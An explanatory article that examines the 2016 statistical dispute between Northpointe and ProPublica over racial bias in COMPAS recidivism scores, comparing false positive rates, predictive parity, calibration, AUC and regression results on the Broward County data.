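# Northpointe's July 2016 rebuttal of ProPublica's COMPAS analysis and ProPublica's reply

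## What were Northpointe and ProPublica arguing about?

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is software that U.S. courts, jails and probation departments use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. On May 23, 2016, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, which reported that the software's scores were biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, issued a technical rebuttal on July 8, and ProPublica answered it three weeks later. Both sides used the same records from Broward County, Florida, and the same basic counts. They disagreed about which rates calculated from those counts show whether a score treats two groups fairly.

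### COMPAS in Broward County

Tim Brennan and Dave Wells founded Northpointe in 1989. Brennan taught statistics at the University of Colorado, and Wells ran a corrections program in Michigan. They sold the company in 2011 to Constellation Software, a Toronto conglomerate, and it now trades as equivant. Its core product uses the answers to 137 questions, some given by defendants and the rest taken from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to jail and how often the person got into fights at school, but none are about race. Northpointe does not publish the formula that turns the answers into scores, so outsiders can check the scores only by comparing them with what people went on to do.

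Each defendant assessed before trial in Broward received at least three scores, for the risk of reoffending, of violence, and of failing to appear in court. The scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "Low", 5 to 7 "Medium" and 8 to 10 "High". Most of the argument concerns the general recidivism score, which covers any new offence, including misdemeanors.

Broward's sheriff adopted COMPAS in 2008 to relieve crowded jails without building another one. The office would use the scores to identify defendants who posed little enough risk to release on bail. According to Angwin and colleagues, the system cost about $22,000 a year, and nearly everyone arrested in the county received a score soon after booking, except people facing murder and other capital charges. Judges saw the scores at pretrial hearings, but it is uncertain how much weight they gave them. John Hurley, the judge who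 oversaw most of those hearings, told the reporters he had not relied on COMPAS in a couple of years.

The sheriff's office also said that Broward did not use the scores in sentencing. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, compared more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the software was introduced, and its findings are hard to reconcile with that claim. Sentences of confinement became less common for both black and white defendants, but the gap between the two groups widened. The scores may have affected sentencing indirectly, through decisions about who was jailed while awaiting trial.

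*Machine Bias* reported two disparities. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low-risk score, compared with 28% of black defendants. The article acknowledged that the software made mistakes about equally often for both groups, but objected that the kind of mistake differed. ProPublica also ran regressions that adjusted for criminal history, age and sex, and reported that a racial gap remained.

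### How ProPublica built the data

The reporters chose Florida partly for its strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica built its dataset. The Broward sheriff's office gave ProPublica the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, since that was the county's main use of the tool. It then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. It used jail and prison records to subtract time in custody, and took each person's race from the sheriff's classifications.

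Matching people by name and birthday goes wrong when a clerk mistypes either one. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found an error rate of 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

In this dispute, to "reoffend" means to be arrested or charged with a new offence within about two years of the score. ProPublica took the two-year window from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. ProPublica did not count traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing a court date, or charges for crimes committed before the score.

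The reporters also had to decide which scores counted as a prediction that someone would reoffend. They set this threshold, called the cut point, at 5, which put Medium and High scores together in a "higher risk" group. Northpointe calls this group "Not Low". ProPublica again based its choice on the company's guide, which says that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones.

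### The counts and the rates

After ProPublica removed people for whom it thought it had less than two years of information, 7,214 remained. Of these, 3,696 were black and 2,454 white.

| | Low risk, did not reoffend | Higher risk, did not reoffend | Low risk, reoffended | Higher risk, reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

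Every rate in the main dispute comes from these eight numbers. Take the black defendants.

The **base rate** is the share of the group that reoffended. Adding 532 and 1,369 gives 1,901 reoffenders out of 3,696, or 51%.

The **false positive rate** is the share of people who did not reoffend who had a higher-risk score: 805 of 1,795, or 45%. The **false negative rate** is the share of people who did reoffend who had a low-risk score: 532 of 1,901, or 28%. A score has error-rate balance when both rates are equal across groups, which is the standard that ProPublica's finding implies.

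Predictive values instead group people by score. The **positive predictive value** is the share of higher-risk people who reoffended. Of the 2,174 higher-risk people (805 plus 1,369), 1,369 reoffended, or 63%. The **negative predictive value** is the share of low-risk people who did not reoffend, which was 990 of 1,522, or 65%. Northpointe's main standard, predictive parity, requires similar predictive values for Black and white defendants at a given cut point.

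Both sides used the number of black defendants who had a higher-risk score and did not reoffend, which was 805. ProPublica divided it by the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend and got 45%. Northpointe divided it by the 2,174 black defendants with higher-risk scores and got 37%, the share of higher-risk ratings that turned out wrong. For white defendants, the corresponding figures were 23% and 41%. So the higher-risk rating was wrong slightly more often for white defendants, even though white defendants who did not reoffend were about half as likely as their black counterparts to have received it.

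In its July reply, ProPublica made the easy mistake of confusing the two denominators. It described 1,488 white defendants as "categorized as higher risk" and said 349 of them were not arrested again. But 1,488 is the number of white defendants who did not reoffend, and only 854 white defendants had higher-risk scores.

**Calibration** is a stricter condition than predictive parity at one cut point. A score is calibrated across groups if black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate at each value from 1 to 10. For example, if 60% of black defendants who score 7 reoffend, 60% of white defendants who score 7 must too. The table of counts can't show whether the scores are calibrated, because it combines the ten scores into two groups. Black and white defendants who score 5 or higher could reoffend at the same overall rate but at different rates at 6 or 9. Northpointe argues for predictive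 parity in its report but does not test calibration at each score, although people often credit it with doing so.

### Errors in the shared data

ProPublica published its files, and they became a standard test set for researchers developing methods to make algorithms fair. No one publicly identified a serious mistake in how ProPublica had assembled them until three years later. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their score and found some who should not have been included.

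The criminal records stop at about April 1, 2016, so anyone scored after April 1, 2014 had less than two years of follow-up and should have been left out of a two-year sample. ProPublica dropped these late cases if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. A person arrested after six months has reoffended within two years whatever happens next, but keeping such people while dropping the non-reoffenders scored in the same months meant that all 998 late cases in the file were reoffenders.

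Removing them lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. An earlier cutoff of mid-January 2014, which allows for time spent in custody, gives 36.3%. The next table shows the rates for each group, calculated from ProPublica's counts and from Barenstein's corrected counts.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
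| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |

The correction cannot change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and it removes none of those people. The false negative rates barely change, because 62% of the 998 extra reoffenders were in the higher-risk group, compared with 63% of the reoffenders who belonged in the sample.

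ProPublica's main finding therefore holds after its mistake is corrected. The rates that change are the predictive values, which matter most to Northpointe. They shift by between 7 and 11 percentage points, and the gap between the groups in positive predictive value grows from about 4 points to 6. On the corrected counts, slightly more than half of white defendants with a higher-risk score had no new arrest within two years. Barenstein points out that Northpointe, which had worked from the same files, also missed the error.

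The files have smaller faults, which Barenstein lists but mostly does not address. The last 756 people in the original numbering are missing from the two-year file for no stated reason. ProPublica could not find a matching case for 719 people, some of whom are among those 756. Very few scores date from June and July 2013, a gap already present in the data the county supplied. Someone who moved to another state and committed a crime there may not be counted as a reoffender. None of these faults obviously skews the data by race, but nobody has ruled that out.

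### Arrests and crimes

A larger problem, which reprocessing the files can't fix, is that COMPAS is meant to predict future crime, but both sides checked it against future arrests. Some people commit crimes and escape arrest, and how many depends partly on where the police look.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) illustrates this with neighborhoods. A person who lives in a heavily policed area is more likely to be rearrested, so a tool that uses the address will predict arrests better. It will also wrongly suggest that this person is more likely to commit a crime. If Broward's police were quicker to arrest black residents than white residents for the same conduct, then part of the gap between the 51% and 39% base rates comes from policing. The error rates and the predictive values would both be inaccurate, since both depend on who is counted as having reoffended.

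The same paper notes that counting only arrests for violent crime would give a more meaningful outcome but far fewer cases to work with. In ProPublica's violent-crime file, 736 of 6,454 people had a new violent offence on record. For offences of any kind, the figure was 3,251 of 7,214.

*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) ran its method on the COMPAS data only as a technical comparison, cautioning that the data lack reliable ground truth. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) accepts rearrest within two years as a stand-in for reoffending, but calls that choice "highly qualified". The lack of reliable ground truth matters little in practice to the 2016 dispute, because both sides accepted the same stand-in, but it matters much more to anyone who wants to conclude from either side's numbers whether COMPAS is fair.

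### The July documents

Northpointe had already rejected ProPublica's analysis in a letter that *Machine Bias* quoted. Its full answer was a 37-page report dated July 8, 2016, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*, by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Northpointe's co-founder, Tim Brennan. According to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the report concluded that ProPublica had used statistics that did not account for the groups' different base rates, and that the right statistics, applied to the same data, show the scores are equally accurate for black and white defendants.

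ProPublica published its reply, by Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson, on July 29, according to a footnote in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Angwin and Larson stood by the original findings and argued that a score can look unbiased to the judge who uses it but still be unfair to the defendants it wrongly marks as likely to reoffend. For the statistics, they referred readers to a companion piece, *Technical Response to Northpointe*, in which ProPublica addressed the company's objections one at a time, conceding a few but denying that any of them changed the result.

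## Which error rates should be compared between black and white defendants?

Northpointe did not dispute the arithmetic behind ProPublica's false positive rates of 45% and 23%, but objected that such rates are the wrong way to judge whether a risk score is biased. Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan based this objection, the core of their July report, on a distinction between two ways of counting mistakes.

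### Model errors and target population errors

Northpointe uses "model errors" for the false positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend who had been rated higher-risk, and the false negative rate, which is the share of people who reoffended who had been rated low-risk. It uses "target population errors" for the share of people rated higher-risk who did not reoffend and the share of people rated low-risk who did.

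In *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, an independent review of the exchange, Hamilton (2019) found neither term in Northpointe's earlier public documents and accused the company of presenting terms it had coined as standard. But the underlying distinction is older. Northpointe's report cites *A new conceptual approach to teaching the interpretation of clinical tests* (2004), which also discusses two types of false positive and false negative rates.

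Northpointe preferred target population errors because a judge or probation officer who sees a score does not know whether the person will reoffend. The official can use the fact that 63% of black defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended, but not the fact that 45% of black non-reoffenders had that rating, because nobody can yet tell who the non-reoffenders are. The company concluded that model errors are "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice ...".

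Northpointe called the large racial gap in model errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" when groups have different distributions of scores. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of people rated higher-risk reoffend, and 30% of people rated low-risk do. But 600 people in group A are rated higher-risk, compared with 300 in group B.

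| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffenders with a higher-risk rating | 240 of 520 | 120 of 610 |
| False positive rate | 46% | 20% |
| Reoffenders with a low-risk rating | 120 of 480 | 210 of 390 |
| False negative rate | 25% | 54% |

These rates resemble the ones in Broward, even though each rating means the same thing in both groups. Hamilton finds an inconsistency in Northpointe's report, where Northpointe criticizes model errors for ignoring base rates but elsewhere attributes the gap in those errors to base rates. The example helps show that both statements can be true. The formula for a false positive rate does not include the base rate, but a group with a higher base rate will usually have more people with high scores, including some who never reoffend.

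So a gap in false positive rates is not enough to prove bias. The example doesn't prove that COMPAS was unbiased either, because its ratings are equally accurate for both groups by assumption. Northpointe still had to show from the data that this was true of COMPAS.

The practical argument also applies less widely than Northpointe suggested. A judge cannot apply a false positive rate to the person in court, but a county deciding whether to keep the software can look back on years of outcomes and check how COMPAS rated the people who did not reoffend. Northpointe has used error rates this way itself. Hamilton points out that the company's 2017 guide for practitioners cited similar false positive and false negative rates in a California county sample as "evidence of model error fairness".

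### Northpointe's corrected tables

Northpointe recalculated the errors its own way, for both the general recidivism score and the separate score for violence.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 37% | 41% |
| Low risk, reoffended | 35% | 29% |
| Higher risk of violence, no new violent offence | 79% | 83% |
| Low risk of violence, new violent offence | 9% | 7% |

For the general score, the racial gaps in Northpointe's error rates are 4 and 6 percentage points, compared with 21 and 20 in ProPublica's. Northpointe described these smaller gaps as predictive parity.

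Appendix A of its report tests that description statistically. It divides the predictive value for white defendants by the one for black defendants, so a ratio of 1 means equality. The ratio for positive predictive value is 0.939, with a confidence interval from 0.880 to 1.00, which just reaches equality. The ratio for negative predictive value is 1.09, with an interval from 1.04 to 1.15. Because that interval excludes 1, low-risk ratings were correct measurably more often for white defendants.

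Northpointe nevertheless found no overall difference, because the two ratios point in opposite directions. The higher-risk rating was right more often for black defendants and the low-risk rating was right more often for white defendants, so COMPAS was not more accurate for either group on both counts. Requiring both ratios to point the same way is a sensible rule for deciding which of two tests is better, but it is a weak check on equality because two large differences in opposite directions would pass.

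Hamilton tested the two gaps separately on a smaller sample of 5,278 people and found both statistically significant. Correcting ProPublica's data error has a similar effect. Repeating the Appendix A calculation with Barenstein's corrected counts gives a positive ratio of 0.89 (interval 0.81 to 0.97) and a negative ratio of 1.08 (interval 1.04 to 1.13), and neither interval now includes 1.

Whether COMPAS satisfies predictive parity also depends on the definition. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) defines it as equal positive predictive values for black and white defendants and finds, using ProPublica's original files, that COMPAS meets this standard at the cut points of interest. Northpointe's definition also requires equal negative predictive values, and COMPAS meets it only approximately.

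Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants with the same rating: 63% against 59% in the higher-risk group, and 35% against 29% in the low-risk group. Hamilton reads the gap in negative predictive values as a disparate impact on black defendants. This reading is hard to follow, because the errors behind the gap are low ratings given to people who then reoffended. If a given rating had overstated the risk of black defendants compared with white ones, black defendants with that rating should have reoffended less often. As far as arrests and charges can show, they reoffended more often.

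These gaps provide little evidence about calibration, which requires black and white defendants with the same score, from 1 to 10, to reoffend at the same rate. By Hamilton's count, 27% of black defendants and 11% of white defendants scored 8 or more. These scores made up nearly half of the black higher-risk group but only about a third of the white one. Even a perfectly calibrated score could therefore have a higher positive predictive value for black defendants. Chouldechova points out more generally that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a particular cut point when groups have different score distributions.

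### The base-rate charge

*Machine Bias* called the scores "remarkably unreliable" in forecasting violent crime because only 20% of the people predicted to commit violent crimes did so. Northpointe accused ProPublica of the base-rate fallacy, judging a probability without considering how common the event is. By Northpointe's figures, 21% of defendants with a higher-risk rating went on to commit a violent offence (the positive predictive value), about twice the base rate of 11% among all defendants.

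When an event is rare, even a much better test produces mostly false alarms. If 110 of 1,000 people will commit a violent offence, a test that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else will flag 88 future offenders and 178 other people. Its positive predictive value is only 33%.

Northpointe was right that the violence forecast's 20% accuracy does not by itself show that the test is bad, but the figure still matters to a judge. Northpointe itself argued that officials should look at target population errors, and for the higher-risk violence rating those were 79% for black defendants and 83% for white defendants. A judge who took the rating as a forecast of violence would have been wrong about four times in five.

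Northpointe made the same accusation about ProPublica's analysis as a whole. ProPublica answered in its technical response that it had accounted for base rates in a regression and had also calculated likelihood ratios, which do not depend on base rates. The positive likelihood ratio is the share of reoffenders who were rated higher risk divided by the share of non-reoffenders who were. It was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica inferred that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than black defendants with higher scores.

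The counts contradict this, since the figures were 59% and 63%. A likelihood ratio gives the factor by which a rating multiplies the odds of reoffending, so the result depends on the odds at the start:

- For black defendants, the starting odds were 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06. Multiplying by 1.61 gives about 1.70, which is a probability of 63%.
- For white defendants, the starting odds were 966 to 1,488, or 0.65. Multiplying by 2.23 gives about 1.45, which is a probability of 59%.

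A higher-risk rating raised the odds of reoffending more for white defendants than for black defendants, but white defendants started from lower odds. ProPublica did not account for this difference in starting odds when it replied to the charge that it had neglected base rates.

### The defendant's perspective

Angwin and Larson made the stronger reply in their article, where they argued from the perspective of defendants "wrongly classified as future criminals". Someone who will not reoffend has reason to ask how often people like them are rated higher-risk anyway. In Broward, 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend.

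ProPublica quoted Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University, in support. Gelman said that a system "could be calibrated correctly" and still be unfair to different groups. It might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective, he said, but "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased". He was describing what is possible, so his point does not depend on whether anyone had shown COMPAS to be calibrated.

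Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, told ProPublica that "the whole point of due process is accuracy" and objected to "a 40% inaccurate result, that is skewed against a subordinated group". She was combining two different error rates. The 40% is roughly the share of higher-risk ratings that proved wrong, which was slightly larger for white defendants. The skew against black defendants appears in the false positive rate.

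*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) argues that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker, while error-rate balance may matter more to applicants deciding how to act, particularly when they can influence their own outcomes. For example, a job applicant has less reason to acquire a skill if employers often turn away people who have it. Similarly, a person who expects a higher-risk rating whatever they do gains less from staying out of trouble.

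The 805 black defendants who were rated higher risk but did not reoffend can be counted only in hindsight, and Northpointe could fairly respond that nobody can identify them on the day of the score. But any consequences of their ratings fell on them before anyone knew the outcome.

Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "bias". In August 2016 the data scientist Abe Gong (2016) told Larson on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that the two sides were "talking past each other". In the statistical sense, a score is biased if its predictions are systematically too high or too low, and unequal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient to show that. Gong asked whether ProPublica was claiming statistical bias or a broader unfairness. Larson had argued earlier in the exchange that people who use a score choose a threshold, and that defendants above it face more consequences. He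 replied to Gong's question only that Gong should look more closely at the published articles.

ProPublica's evidence supports a claim of unequal burdens much better than it supports a claim of statistical bias. *Machine Bias* did not separate the two claims.

### Did COMPAS rate too many black defendants as higher risk?

Angwin and Larson also argued that COMPAS had overestimated black defendants' risk of reoffending and underestimated white defendants' risk. Among black defendants, 51% reoffended, but COMPAS put 59% in the higher-risk group. Among white defendants, 39% reoffended, but COMPAS put 35% in that group.

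This comparison restates the errors ProPublica had already reported, because the number of higher-risk people minus the number of reoffenders always equals the false positives minus the false negatives. For black defendants that is 805 minus 532, so 273 too many people were rated higher-risk. For white defendants it is 349 minus 461, so 112 too few were. The comparison also treats a higher-risk rating as a prediction that the person will reoffend, although the higher-risk group includes everyone whom Northpointe labels "Medium".

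ProPublica's comparison of 59% with 51% depends heavily on the cut point. If the higher-risk group starts at 6 instead of 5, it contains 49% of black defendants, slightly fewer than the 51% who reoffended. By ProPublica's reasoning, COMPAS would then be underestimating black defendants' risk. Yet the false positive rates would be 34% for black defendants and 15% for white defendants, a larger relative disparity than at 5. Larson made a better argument when he told Gong that tables in Northpointe's own report showed higher false positive rates for black defendants at 5 and every higher threshold.

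Barenstein's corrected counts include 349 false positives and 314 false negatives among white defendants, so ProPublica was also wrong that the most likely mistake for a white defendant was a wrongly low rating. COMPAS rated 32% of white defendants as higher risk, and 30% reoffended. Among black defendants, the correction widens the gap between the two rates, with 57% rated higher risk and 43% reoffending.

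Hamilton repeats the original comparison, with almost the same percentages, and treats it as evidence that COMPAS is badly calibrated. But the comparison uses only group totals at one cut point, so it cannot establish whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate. Hamilton also notes that at a cut point of 8, the number of people COMPAS rated as higher risk was far below the number who went on to reoffend in both groups.

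### The mislabeled rates

Northpointe also accused ProPublica of presenting model errors as if they were target population errors. The main evidence is a table in *Machine Bias*, where the row "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend" gives 44.9% for African Americans and 23.5% for whites. Most readers would take this to mean that 44.9% of black defendants labeled higher risk did not reoffend. That share is actually 37%, and 44.9% is the false positive rate. The row for lower-risk defendants has the same problem.

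| Row in *Machine Bias* | Printed figures | Share of people with that label |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled higher risk, didn't reoffend | Black 44.9%, white 23.5% | Black 37%, white 41% |
| Labeled lower risk, did reoffend | Black 28.0%, white 47.7% | Black 35%, white 29% |

The labels matter because the two groups change places in both rows. Below the table, Angwin and colleagues added that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants "to be labeled a higher risk but not actually re-offend". That is also inaccurate if read literally, as a share of all defendants in each group. It happened to 22% of black defendants (805 of 3,696) and 14% of white defendants (349 of 2,454), so it was about one and a half times as likely for black defendants.

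ProPublica answered Northpointe's accusation with "Not so" and explained that it had reported true and false positive rates. The reporters had calculated those rates, but Northpointe's complaint was about how they had labeled them. The July article repeated the labeling error. Besides its mistake about the 1,488 white non-reoffenders, it reported that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, compared with 23% of similarly scored white defendants. Among defendants with higher-risk ratings, the correct figures were 37% for black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% for white defendants (349 of 854).

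Northpointe was right about the labels, but ProPublica's methodology article, published with the original story, gave the full counts and correctly described the 45% and 23% as shares of the defendants who did not reoffend. Correcting the labels changes what those percentages mean but not the size of the gap in false positive rates.

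## What did the other statistical tests show?

Northpointe and ProPublica argued over several tests besides the error rates. Some used the full range of scores instead of splitting defendants at a score of 5. In two cases, the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same result.

### Accuracy equity

Northpointe used "accuracy equity" to mean that COMPAS ranks black and white defendants equally well. It measured this with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person of the same race who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.692 for black defendants and 0.693 for white defendants (p = 0.924), so a gap at least that large would appear 92% of the time if the true values were equal.

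ProPublica had already found much the same thing. Its methodology article used concordance, a related measure that also accounts for when people reoffend, and reported 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for black defendants.

But equal AUCs can't rule out the bias ProPublica alleged, because each AUC only compares people within the same group. Suppose someone added two points to every black defendant's score and let the scale run to 12. The ranking among black defendants would not change, so neither would their AUC, but many more black defendants who never reoffended would now score 5 or higher.

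For each possible cut point, the curve plots the share of reoffenders who score at or above it against the share of non-reoffenders who do, which is the false positive rate. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reanalysis that Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published in September 2016, gives the counts for two cut points.

| Group and cut point | Non-reoffenders at or above it | Reoffenders at or above it |
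|---|---|---|
| White, 8 | 5% | 20% |
| Black, 8 | 14% | 38% |
| White, 5 | 22% | 50% |
| Black, 5 | 42% | 72% |

All four points fit on one smooth curve. Black defendants are further along it at either cut point because more of them have high scores. Two groups can therefore have the same curve, and the same AUC, but very different error rates at a cut point of 5.

ProPublica objected that Northpointe had drawn smoothed curves, although the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. ProPublica plotted unsmoothed curves and said they showed clear differences between the groups. Smoothing can hide such differences at particular scores, but there is little evidence that it produced the equal AUCs. Flores and colleagues calculated AUCs of 0.70 for black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants, and found no significant difference.

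Hamilton makes a better objection, that the AUC is calculated entirely from false positive and true positive rates. Northpointe had dismissed false positive and false negative rates as useless to practitioners, but a judge can't apply an AUC to the person in court either.

The AUC also does little to show whether the score is good enough to use. ProPublica quoted a rule of thumb from Northpointe's validation study that an AUC of 0.70 or above is satisfactory and one of 0.60 to 0.70 is "low to moderate". By that rule, COMPAS falls just short of satisfactory for both groups.

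### Counting only High scores

Northpointe complained that ProPublica had inflated the errors by combining Medium scores with High ones. Lowering the cutoff does raise the false positive rate, because it can only add people to the higher-risk group. It also made the higher-risk rating less reliable. In the counts from Flores and colleagues, 35% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants who scored 5 or more did not reoffend, compared with 25% and 27% of those who scored 8 or more.

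But the racial gap in false positive rates remained when ProPublica counted only High scores. The rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, while the ratio of the black rate to the white rate rose from about two to about three. The stricter cutoff also missed many more reoffenders, since 62% of black reoffenders and 80% of white reoffenders scored below 8.

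Flores and colleagues argued that standard practice is to test both groupings, and criticized ProPublica for using only one. However, ProPublica had reported the High-only result in its original methodology article. Flores and colleagues found the same disparity with both groupings in their reanalysis, although they described the results as "a somewhat different pattern".

They also made the more basic argument that COMPAS estimates probabilities, so treating everyone above a cutoff score as a predicted reoffender creates a "false dichotomy". This is a fair criticism of calling a Medium score a wrong prediction whenever the person doesn't reoffend. But the error rates are still relevant, because a court that uses the score has to decide whether to release the defendant.

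Northpointe also said that Broward might have used different norm sets, the reference populations that COMPAS uses to convert a raw score into a number from 1 to 10. A different norm set could move the boundary between Low and Medium. ProPublica replied that it had used the labels Northpointe's software gave each defendant. That answer is enough for a study of what judges saw, but it doesn't establish that a score of 5 always represented the same raw score.

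### The survival model

ProPublica also fitted a Cox model, a regression that analyzes how long people go before reoffending. It estimates the hazard, the rate at which people who have not yet reoffended do so at a given time. Because the model accounts for different lengths of follow-up, ProPublica could include people it had observed for less than two years. The sample had 10,314 defendants, including 5,147 who were black and 3,569 who were white.

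Northpointe pointed out that ProPublica's accuracy figures varied between samples and were best for people with complete records. ProPublica called this "correct but misleading", since the survival model could properly use cases that a fixed two-year comparison could not. Neither side mentioned that the survival model's larger sample also had the advantage of not depending on the two-year file, in which Barenstein later found too many reoffenders.

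The model included race, risk level and an interaction between them, which allows the effect of a High score to differ by race. The next table shows the hazards calculated from the model, with low-risk white defendants set to 1.

| | Low | Medium | High | High compared with Low, same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 2.32 | 3.61 | 3.61 times |
| Black | 1.32 | 2.58 | 3.95 | 2.99 times |

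ProPublica focused on the last column. A High score multiplied the hazard by 3.61 for white defendants but only 2.99 for black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently for the two groups. The evidence for this difference is weak, because its p-value was 0.057, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Flores and colleagues argued for a stricter threshold of 0.001 because the sample exceeded 10,000. ProPublica found no significant difference of this kind for the violence score.

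Even if the difference is real, it doesn't mean that COMPAS overstated black defendants' risk, because they had a higher hazard than white defendants at every risk level. Their increase from Low to High was smaller because low-risk black defendants already reoffended at a higher rate than low-risk white defendants.

In its July reply, ProPublica wrote that, after it corrected for age, gender and prior crimes, "black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants." ProPublica's methodology article explains that the published survival model does not include these corrections, and the model's estimates show the opposite.

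ProPublica had made the same mistake with likelihood ratios, when it overlooked the two groups' different starting odds. On the violence score too, white defendants had the higher likelihood ratio but the lower risk:

- For black defendants, the starting odds of a violent offence were 443 to 2,735, or 0.162. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 1.62 gives 0.262, which is a probability of 21%.
- For white defendants, the starting odds were 206 to 2,059, or 0.100. Multiplying by 2.03 gives 0.203, which is a probability of 17%.

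The likelihood ratio and the last column of the survival table both measure how much a rating changes the estimate of someone's risk, not the risk itself.

### "45 percent more likely"

ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher-risk score (5 or more), after controlling for age, sex, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanor, and whether the person reoffended within two years. This figure came from a logistic regression on 6,172 people.

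Northpointe called this "reverse" regression misspecified and said that ProPublica had miscalculated and misinterpreted the results. Flores and colleagues suggested that the reporters had confused cause and outcome, because a score comes before any new offence and so can't be a result of it. ProPublica replied that it had wanted to know whether black and white defendants with similar records received similar scores, not to predict reoffending.

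The arithmetic behind ProPublica's 45% figure is correct, but the figure applies to a much narrower group than ProPublica implied. The regression gave a coefficient of 0.477 for black defendants, which is an odds ratio of 1.61 (*e*^0.477). To convert the odds ratio into probabilities, ProPublica had to choose a baseline. It used the regression's constant, −1.526, which represents a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faces a felony charge and does not reoffend.

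- His odds of a higher-risk score are *e* to the power −1.526, or 0.217, which is a probability of 17.9%.
- For a black man with the same characteristics, the odds are 0.217 × 1.61, or 0.350, which is a probability of 25.9%.

Dividing 25.9% by 17.9% gives 1.45, but this ratio varies with defendants' other characteristics. For a man under 25 with three prior offences, a felony charge and a later arrest, the same regression gives 78% if he is white and 85% if he is black, so the black defendant is only 9% more likely to have a higher-risk score. ProPublica's 77% figure for the violence score has the same limitation.

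ProPublica's regression controlled for future reoffending, which ProPublica said accounted for the difference in base rates. Controlling for reoffending means comparing black reoffenders with white reoffenders, and black non-reoffenders with white non-reoffenders. False positive and false negative rates make the same comparisons, so the regression partly repeats ProPublica's main finding.

The invented groups A and B from the discussion of error rates show why this matters. People with the same rating reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Yet among non-reoffenders, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 240 to 280 in group A and 120 to 490 in group B, an odds ratio of 3.5. The ratio was also 3.5 among reoffenders. A regression that controlled only for reoffending would therefore find a large group effect in these ratings.

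ProPublica's regression also controlled for age and criminal history, which should remove some of this effect. But COMPAS uses information that ProPublica did not have, so the remaining gap could reflect other differences between the defendants.

### Age and the missing inputs

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out parts of the COMPAS formula from its scores. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes a linear formula, in which each extra year of age lowers the raw score by the same amount. The researchers looked at the lowest raw scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history. These scores formed a curve rather than the straight line that a linear formula would produce. The general recidivism score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021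 a year after that.

ProPublica's published regression put people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Rudin and colleagues concluded that the regression was invalid because it assumed a linear effect of age, but age bands don't make that assumption. The bands are crude, however. The regression treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, while Rudin and colleagues estimate that age alone makes the younger person's raw score about 0.74 higher. If black defendants within a band were younger on average, the regression would attribute some of the effect of their age to race.

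The missing inputs are harder to fix because the researchers could reconstruct all four criminal-involvement items that feed into the general score, but none of the 12 items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. Black and white defendants with the same age and record may have answered those questions differently. If so, the regression would show a racial gap even though COMPAS does not use race as an input.

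Such a gap could still be concerning. Hamilton cites Tim Brennan's remark to ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. Whether courts should hold those circumstances against a defendant is a separate question from whether they predict arrest. ProPublica's regression can't show how much of the gap comes from those circumstances.

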